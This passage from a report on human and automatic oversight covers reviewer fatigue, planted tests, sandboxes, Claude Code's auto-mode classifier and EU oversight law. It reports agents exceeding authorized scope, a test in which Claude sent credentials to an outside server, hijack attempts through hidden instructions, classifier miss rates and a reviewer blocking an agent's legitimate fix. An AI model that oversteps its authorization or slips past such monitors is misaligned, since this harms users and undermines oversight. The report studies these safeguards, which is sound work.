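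Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found a less favourable result with shapes that resembled tumours. They compared pairs of observers with single observers who also saw many planted targets. The planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms but left sensitivity about the same. In their other experiment, which used letters, observers with planted targets took 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 seconds for those without.

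### What planted cases measure

The airport knows which images contain a fake, so it can calculate each screener's catch rate. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The study also drew on 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

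Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the planted-image score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item. But the planted-image scores overstated the real catch rate, since screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the planted images. Screeners in a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, judged about a third of planted images unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners came to recognise the images.

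Scoring one person fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than luck. On average, they needed 125 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, and 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person. If an AI agent's developer made one prompt in 100 a test, a user would have to answer more than 21,000 prompts to see 214 tests. The developer could therefore use planted prompts to measure a large group of users much sooner than to identify a careless individual.

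Tests can also change how much reviewers trust the system and their employer. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. Covert tests with real items help prevent this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test people who oversee agents, and suggest that a miss could lead to a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well on the tests instead of doing the job well.

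### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Planted cases make reviewers expect errors, but the machine's answer can still anchor their judgement. A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three. In the first, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it. In the second, they made their own decision before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. According to Ghosh and colleagues, forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

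Dong Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the second of these designs with student teachers in China. The student teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, half of which came with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, those who recorded their own answer first had 1.9 times the odds of ending with the experts' preferred answer as those who saw the advice first.

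When the advice was good, judging first lowered the odds of a right answer by an estimated 18%. That could be chance, but the 95% confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 40%. The possible loss matters because real advice is usually right more than half the time. Suppose people who see the advice first are right in 50% of cases when it is misleading and 70% when it is good (both figures are invented). Yan's estimates would then mean that judging first raises accuracy by about 16 percentage points when the advice is misleading and lowers it by about four when the advice is good. Overall accuracy would rise only if more than about one recommendation in five was misleading. Judging first could still be worthwhile for a system that misleads less often, if its errors were much more harmful than the extra mistakes people would make when its advice was good.

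Forcing does not always work, even when the machine is wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. People may also start completing a forced step out of habit if it looks the same every time, as the students installing apps did with fixed warnings.

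A delay alone seems to help mainly with slips. Chen and Howe explain that when targets are rare, people get used to pressing the "nothing there" button and sometimes press it too soon. Making them wait can prevent these early presses in easy searches, but it doesn't prevent misses in difficult ones. Grigorev's mistake was not a slip, and another 30 seconds would have helped only if he had used them to check the file.

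An approval prompt for an agent also has no separate answer to hide, because the proposed command is the answer. A designer could instead ask users which files they expect the command to change, then show them which files it would affect. That would take too long for routine commands.

### Why two reviewers may not be two checks

If one reviewer catches 66% of dangers and a second, working independently, catches 66% of those the first missed, together they catch 88%. But if the second reviewer trusts the first and properly examines only one in five of the cases the first approved, the pair catches about 70%, only slightly more than one reviewer alone.

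Two reviewers can catch fewer mistakes than one working alone. If each relaxes because they expect the other to catch mistakes, and each catch rate falls to 40%, together they catch only 64% of mistakes. Two equally good reviewers do worse than one whenever relying on each other pushes each catch rate below about 42%.

Two reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same dangers, because the same cases are hard for both. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. Becker and colleagues report that one study found a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another found that it did not. Anthropic's testers and its classifier showed a similar overlap in what they missed.

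The rule for combining two opinions also matters. If either reviewer can refuse a request, the pair will catch more dangers but raise more false alarms. Two independent reviewers who each refuse 2% of harmless requests would together refuse about 4%. If both must refuse, false alarms almost disappear, but two independent reviewers who each catch 66% of dangers would together stop only 44%. Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses a compromise in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree.

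A second reviewer helps most when they judge the case without seeing the first decision and can consult different evidence. If an agent proposes a command, one person might read it while the other inspects the files it would affect. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer should not benefit from approval. Individual programmers rarely have a second reviewer available, and even in a company a second review roughly doubles the labour.

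### Rotation and limits on workload

Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied moved between four positions about every 20 minutes, so nobody watched the X-ray screen for long. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners got worse at detecting planted images after ten minutes when the workload was high. Detection fell by only 2% at first, then faster. Busy periods may differ from quiet ones in other ways, so we can't tell from the records how much of the drop came from fatigue.

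Mackworth's clock test supports giving people breaks, since even a telephone call restored detection. Breaks probably help most when people review cases continuously. For a programmer who answers 50 prompts scattered over a day, limiting the number of prompts may help more than a rest.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and shared shifts for people who oversee agents. They also recommend that reviewers regularly practise doing the task unaided, so that they keep the skill they need to judge it, and that targets rewarding fast approval be removed. If an employer introduces breaks but keeps such targets, reviewers have a reason to rush their work in the remaining time.

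### Which remedies have the best evidence

The list below ranks remedies by how well researchers have tested them, not by how much each would help in a particular job.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted test cases | Several controlled experiments, and airport scores that predict covert-test results | Little or no benefit for dangers unlike the planted ones |
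| 2 | Judging before seeing the answer | Controlled experiments with wrong advice | No benefit in one experiment with 373 people, and users dislike it |
| 3 | Fuller information about consequences | One experiment with a large reduction in unsafe approvals | Only 20 people per format, and half the requests were unsafe |
| 4 | Breaks and rotation | Laboratory watches and airport records | Most prompts do not involve a long watch |
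| 5 | Second reviewers | Experiments with conflicting results | Reviewers miss the same cases or rely on each other |
| 6 | Better-timed checks and plan approval | Experiments on time saved and on ways of reviewing plans | No measurement of harm prevented |

Fuller information deserves an early trial despite its third place, because it deals directly with commands that users can't interpret. Combining remedies should help too, but errors can remain. The airport screeners in Buser's study had passed a selection process, trained for the job, changed position every 20 minutes and faced planted threats throughout their shifts, but still missed about a fifth of the items in the covert tests.

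## Automatic safeguards in place of the human check

Even skilled, well-supported reviewers miss some dangers, so engineers also design systems in which a mistaken click or approval does little damage. In the safety hierarchy, these designs are engineering controls. They already work well against password phishing, and developers of AI agents are now building similar controls.

### Sign-in that a deceived user cannot give away

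A phishing page steals a password by imitating a real sign-in page. One-time codes give limited protection because the victim can type the code into the fake page too, and the attacker can use it within seconds. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a phone, computer or password manager creates for one account on one website, and it leaves the victim with nothing to type. A security key is a small separate device that does the same job.

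When the user registers, the device keeps the private key and gives the website the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. At each later sign-in, the website sends a random number called a challenge. The browser sends the device the address of the site the user is actually visiting, and the device looks for a matching passkey. If it has one, the user confirms with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with the address. The website checks the signature with the public key.

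An employee who follows a link to a perfect copy of example.com at examp1e.com may overlook the digit, but the browser compares the addresses exactly, and the device has no passkey for the copy. If the attacker forwards a challenge from the real site, the browser will not let the copy use the real site's passkey. Each signature also answers only one challenge, so an attacker could not reuse an old signature.

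In 2022 attackers sent text messages to at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare, and three typed their passwords into a fake sign-in page. The attackers could not get in because Cloudflare also required a security key. Google research published in 2019 found that codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attacks, and that nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. The people in Google's research who chose security keys may have been unusually careful, but the three Cloudflare employees had already given away their passwords when the key requirement blocked the attack.

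Account recovery remains a weak point. Someone who loses their phone needs another way in, often an emailed link or a call to a help desk, and an attacker can pose as that person. If the attacker calls the help desk, the worker who answers becomes the last line of defence. Many sites also still accept a password instead of a passkey, and users can be tricked into entering it on a fake page. Passkeys do not stop malicious attachments or fraudulent invoices, and malware on a computer can copy the token that keeps a user signed in.

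### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that limits what an agent's commands can reach, whatever the agent or the user intends. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read files and change those in the project folder, but have no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits, and commands that stay within them mostly run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

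That figure measures how often users are interrupted, not how much harm is prevented. But a user who would have seen 100 prompts now sees 16, and each is more likely to deserve attention because it concerns an action outside the limits.

The sandbox also works when the user is the one deceived. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the action matched the user's request would not have flagged the transfer, because the instructions included it, but blocking network access would have stopped it.

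A sandbox protects only what lies outside it. An agent can still damage the project folder, and if it has network access it can leak any data it can read, as Anthropic's documentation warns. Sandboxes also obstruct legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. Zhong and colleagues found that an ill-suited sandbox contributed to the problems in 41 of the 290 reports they studied. Some products offer to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox, which brings back the confirmation prompt. Repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

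For Claude Cowork, a product for office work, Anthropic runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has shared. The company reasons that people who cannot read commands should not have to approve exceptions, so the boundary should be absolute.

### Fixed prohibitions

A written instruction to an agent is weaker than a rule that software enforces. In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent did not follow the user's explicit instructions. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model during a long session. Software enforces a deny rule even when the rule is not in that text.

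However, many prohibitions are hard to turn into deny rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that software projects write in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code, with the product's built-in controls. An automatic classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and human reviewers' labels support a lower figure. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns do not inspect.

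### Undo

Undo lets a harmful action happen but makes it reversible. Claude Code can rewind to an earlier checkpoint, but this restores only files the agent edited directly, not those changed by shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Zhong and colleagues built a more complete version called YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see what changed and return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the harm in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, so protection again depended on the user noticing the harm and rejecting them.

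A harder test in *Shall We Approve?* used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With YoloFS, 35% of the tasks ended in harm, apparently before any final review by a user. The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a container that it can restore. A separate AI reviewer gets a report of what the command did, then keeps the result or has the system reverse it. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. Without the report, the same reviewer allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. Like the people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the AI reviewer did much better when it had information about the consequences.

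Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a password leak, a sent message or a payment, so Caper cuts off network access while it tests a command. Grigorev's "terraform destroy" command acted on servers at Amazon, so restoring the files on his laptop would not have brought his database back.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model, the classifier, to make decisions that sandboxes and fixed rules cannot settle. Anthropic says the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without the classifier's review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier unless one of the user's own rules already decides them. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow any code to run.

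The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and the results because they may contain malicious instructions. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts that help it judge an action's consequences, such as whether code is being sent to a public destination.

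More than 20 default rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending private data outside, weakening security settings and interfering with other people's work. A vague request does not count as permission. If a user says "clean up old branches", for example, the classifier should block the deletion of branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

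The review has two stages. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower check in which the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| Review | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
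| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage therefore removes most false alarms but lets more overreach through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if the session is running without a user.

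### The production record

Besides the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database.

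Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. That would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions probably contained more actions, which would have the opposite effect.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it examined or what share of all sessions they were.

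### Outside tests and newer results

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic using artificial attacks. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models in auto mode with hidden instructions, and none succeeded. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds. In August 2026, Willison (2026) described a successful attack by an outside researcher.

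OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, which examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and the agent had to stop and ask the user after only three of the seven refusals. In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. OpenAI warns that the system does not guarantee security, and the reviewer never examines harm done inside the sandbox.

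In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The automatic reviewers missed a much higher share of unauthorized actions when the user's request left out important limits. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but it proposes to delete a colleague's and the reviewer approves.

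Across such tasks, the three reviewers approved 54–93% of the actions that exceeded the limits in the answer key. Yang and colleagues then had the reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits unstated | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
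| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Claude Code's figures for out-of-scope actions rest on only 24 cases, so the results do not measure miss rates in everyday use. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Even a more capable reviewer could have learned those rules only by asking.

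### Objections to automatic review

A reviewer that rarely blocks harmless actions can still interrupt work. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, and these errors are independent, a session with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic says a false block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent finds another way. That argument is reasonable for routine work but not for an emergency. In some runs of the attack that Willison described, Claude noticed a malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

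The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that if an attacker can mislead one language model, the same method may mislead the model that guards it. Auto mode reduces this risk by withholding the material most likely to mislead the classifier, but the classifier sometimes needs that material. When an agent cancels a computing job by number, for example, the job's owner may be named only in an earlier result. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, when the limits were stated, reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without earlier results and 4% with them.

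Willison prefers sandboxes because they enforce the same limits every time, while an AI reviewer may not. Codex combines the two, so a reviewer's mistake matters only for actions that leave the sandbox. Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same commands as its classifier, so people do not provide a fully independent check.

Users of automatic review also depend on its vendor, which writes the default rules, chooses the model and publishes most of the measurements. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can choose another mode, organisations can turn auto mode off, and OpenAI has published the code of its reviewer. An organisation can also plant known dangers in a test environment and measure for itself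 what share the reviewer catches. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

Automatic review could take decisions away from users. Yan's study of everyday agents compared standing rules with approval of every action, and a third group had an automatic reviewer. The reviewer approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group stopped 54% of these unauthorised actions, compared with 60% for those who approved everything themselves, but the groups were too small to tell whether the gap is real. The reviewer therefore removed almost half the prompts and still left every unauthorised action for the user to decide. Auto mode, by contrast, is meant to avoid interrupting the user, and the agent may work around a block without asking.

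### Decisions that only the user can make

The user has to decide whose files a task covers, how much money the agent may spend, and what it may tell other people in the user's name. An organisation can set some of these limits for its staff, but a model can only guess at limits nobody has stated.

Some experienced users keep some decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic chose as examples. An engineer at one switches out of auto mode and checks each action when the agent works on live infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends. A manager at another has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

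Users can make many of these decisions before the agent starts. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each of the three products with the limits stated in the request, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. But the researchers took those limits from the answer key, and a real user has to think of them unaided.

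## Legal duties of human reviewers and who takes the blame

Some decisions stay with a person because the law requires it. The two most relevant laws are from the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone, and Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Regulators enforce both laws against organisations, not individual reviewers, but the reviewer may still take most of the blame when something goes badly wrong.

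### When a person in the loop counts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person keeps some protection and can usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

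An organisation can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the decision, but token involvement is not enough. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out its tests in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. All this must happen before the decision takes effect, and for every person it concerns. If an employer reviews only a random 5% of rejections, the other 95% are still automated decisions, even if it learns a lot about its software's errors.

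The UK has since loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the UK moved in February 2026 from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most of the employers it examined thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, while the evidence suggested that it was making them. In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The software has therefore in effect rejected those applicants, even though a person chose the successful ones. The employer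 must either review everyone properly or treat the rejections as automated and provide the legal safeguards.

A high approval rate does not by itself show whether a reviewer's assessment was genuine. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override the system without penalty.

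The authority to override may not be enough either. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, in a case about the company, the EU's highest court asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score. If it did, Article 22 could apply even though someone at the bank had the power to decide otherwise.

### What Uber's reviewers did

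In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's staff had really reviewed its decisions to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said software had flagged the drivers and a specialist team had then investigated. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation as showing meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

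The appeal judges rejected Uber's claim of human involvement for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the court's view that the reviews were "only a symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had actually intervened.

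The court judged Uber's evidence of review and did not measure how many mistakes the team caught. Uber's employees might have studied the three files carefully and left no proof of it. An interview shows that someone spoke to the driver, but the interviewer may already have made up their mind. The ruling gives organisations a clear reason to document their reviews, but good records alone won't make the reviews catch more errors.

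The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 after finding that, between 2018 and 2022, software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

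PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal, published in November 2025, that would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions for automated decisions. An organisation could then rely on software alone even where a person could have made the decision. This would remove one reason to employ token reviewers, but it would also weaken people's claim to a real reviewer.

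### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duty covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as education and asylum, and AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products. Most coding agents are not high-risk, and their commands are seldom decisions about people, so neither law will usually cover a programmer who approves those commands.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system, called the provider, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

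- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities correspond fairly well to the steps of noticing, understanding, judging and acting. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so an overseer could have all five abilities and still miss most errors. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

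Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an employer buys software to screen applicants, for example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

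### A duty to be aware of a bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU legal rule to name any. They found little in the law's drafting history to explain the choice. They also find it odd that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of the bias, since the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, tiredness and weak accountability. They argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a similar duty, though that article doesn't mention the bias.

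A provider might try to comply by adding a notice that people tend to trust machines too much. Experiments on chatbot notices give little reason to expect this to help much. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the view that such a notice satisfies the law, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider could also overcorrect by having its system cast doubt on its own answers. In signal detection terms, reviewers would then reject more outputs, both correct and incorrect, without getting better at telling them apart.

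A breach would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind. One bad approval is not enough to establish automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. An experiment could test whether a particular review process produces the bias, but rerunning the process for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

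The experts may also disagree about what the right decision was. In an example the paper borrows from other researchers, a provider promises that its hiring software will select people from every group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. Yet inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably consider the process fair. EU discrimination law does not use a fixed 80% threshold, so a reviewer who approved the list has not clearly made a mistake, let alone a biased one.

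The Act's coverage also has a gap. A provider can decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk because, for instance, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then doesn't apply. The exemption assumes that people can review such a system's output without relying on it too much, but automation bias puts that in doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest providers should have to check their safeguards against the bias before claiming the exemption. They also want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty covers more than one bias and changes with the evidence.

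### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its report on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), describes twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed, each with an example.

| Flawed assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will work under the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
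| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists did worse after wrong AI suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a tool's risk scores |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers to England's exam regulator could not change its grading algorithm |
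| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled with an automatic control system |
| Operators have the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time, training and guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments after wrong advice with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments |
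| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in reading risk scores |
| Operators are able to do it | An Uber test driver was distracted before a fatal crash |
| Operators have suitable intentions | Australian staff processed welfare debts under pressure to work fast |

The examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it does. Some also fit more than one row. For example, Boeing had left the automatic system out of the pilots' manuals, so the crashes illustrate missing information as much as problems with teamwork between people and machines.

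The Polish case shows that a formal power to override can mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear rules on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Making the advisers aware of automation bias would not have solved any of these problems.

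Awareness would also not help reviewers who put their employer first. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

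### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also concluded that the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to correct mistakes. The agency and its supplier can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

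Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Planted errors and similar tests could supply some of that evidence. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This process would cause delay, which matters if the algorithm would have done better than the overworked officials it replaced.

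The main reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price include dignity and accountability among the roles a human can fill. Someone about to lose their home may want a person to hear them out, even if software would reach the same decision. They may also need a person to consider a fact that the software has no field for. When an official must sign a decision, a court or journalist can question that official about it.

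These are good arguments for a person who listens and can change the result, but not for a reviewer who signs 50 files a minute. They better support an appeal, which can bring in new information, as it did when an outside doctor read Nick van Terheyden's medical record and reversed Cigna's refusal. However, an appeal helps only those who make one. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal its automated denials. At that rate, 95% of wrong decisions would stand even if every appeal succeeded, assuming that people with good cases are no more likely to appeal than anyone else.

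Accountability can also work against the reviewer. A signature identifies the person who approved a decision, but not the manager who set the time limit or the engineer who built the system.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named the problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame is often the one closest to the accident, even if they had little control over what happened.

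One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but Elish points out that research had shown people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency. A designer who relies on such a handover makes pilot error more likely.

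### The 2018 Uber test-car death

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The operator behind the wheel was there to take over if necessary, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the impact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, and it never correctly predicted her path, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid needless emergency braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator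 to act in the meantime. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

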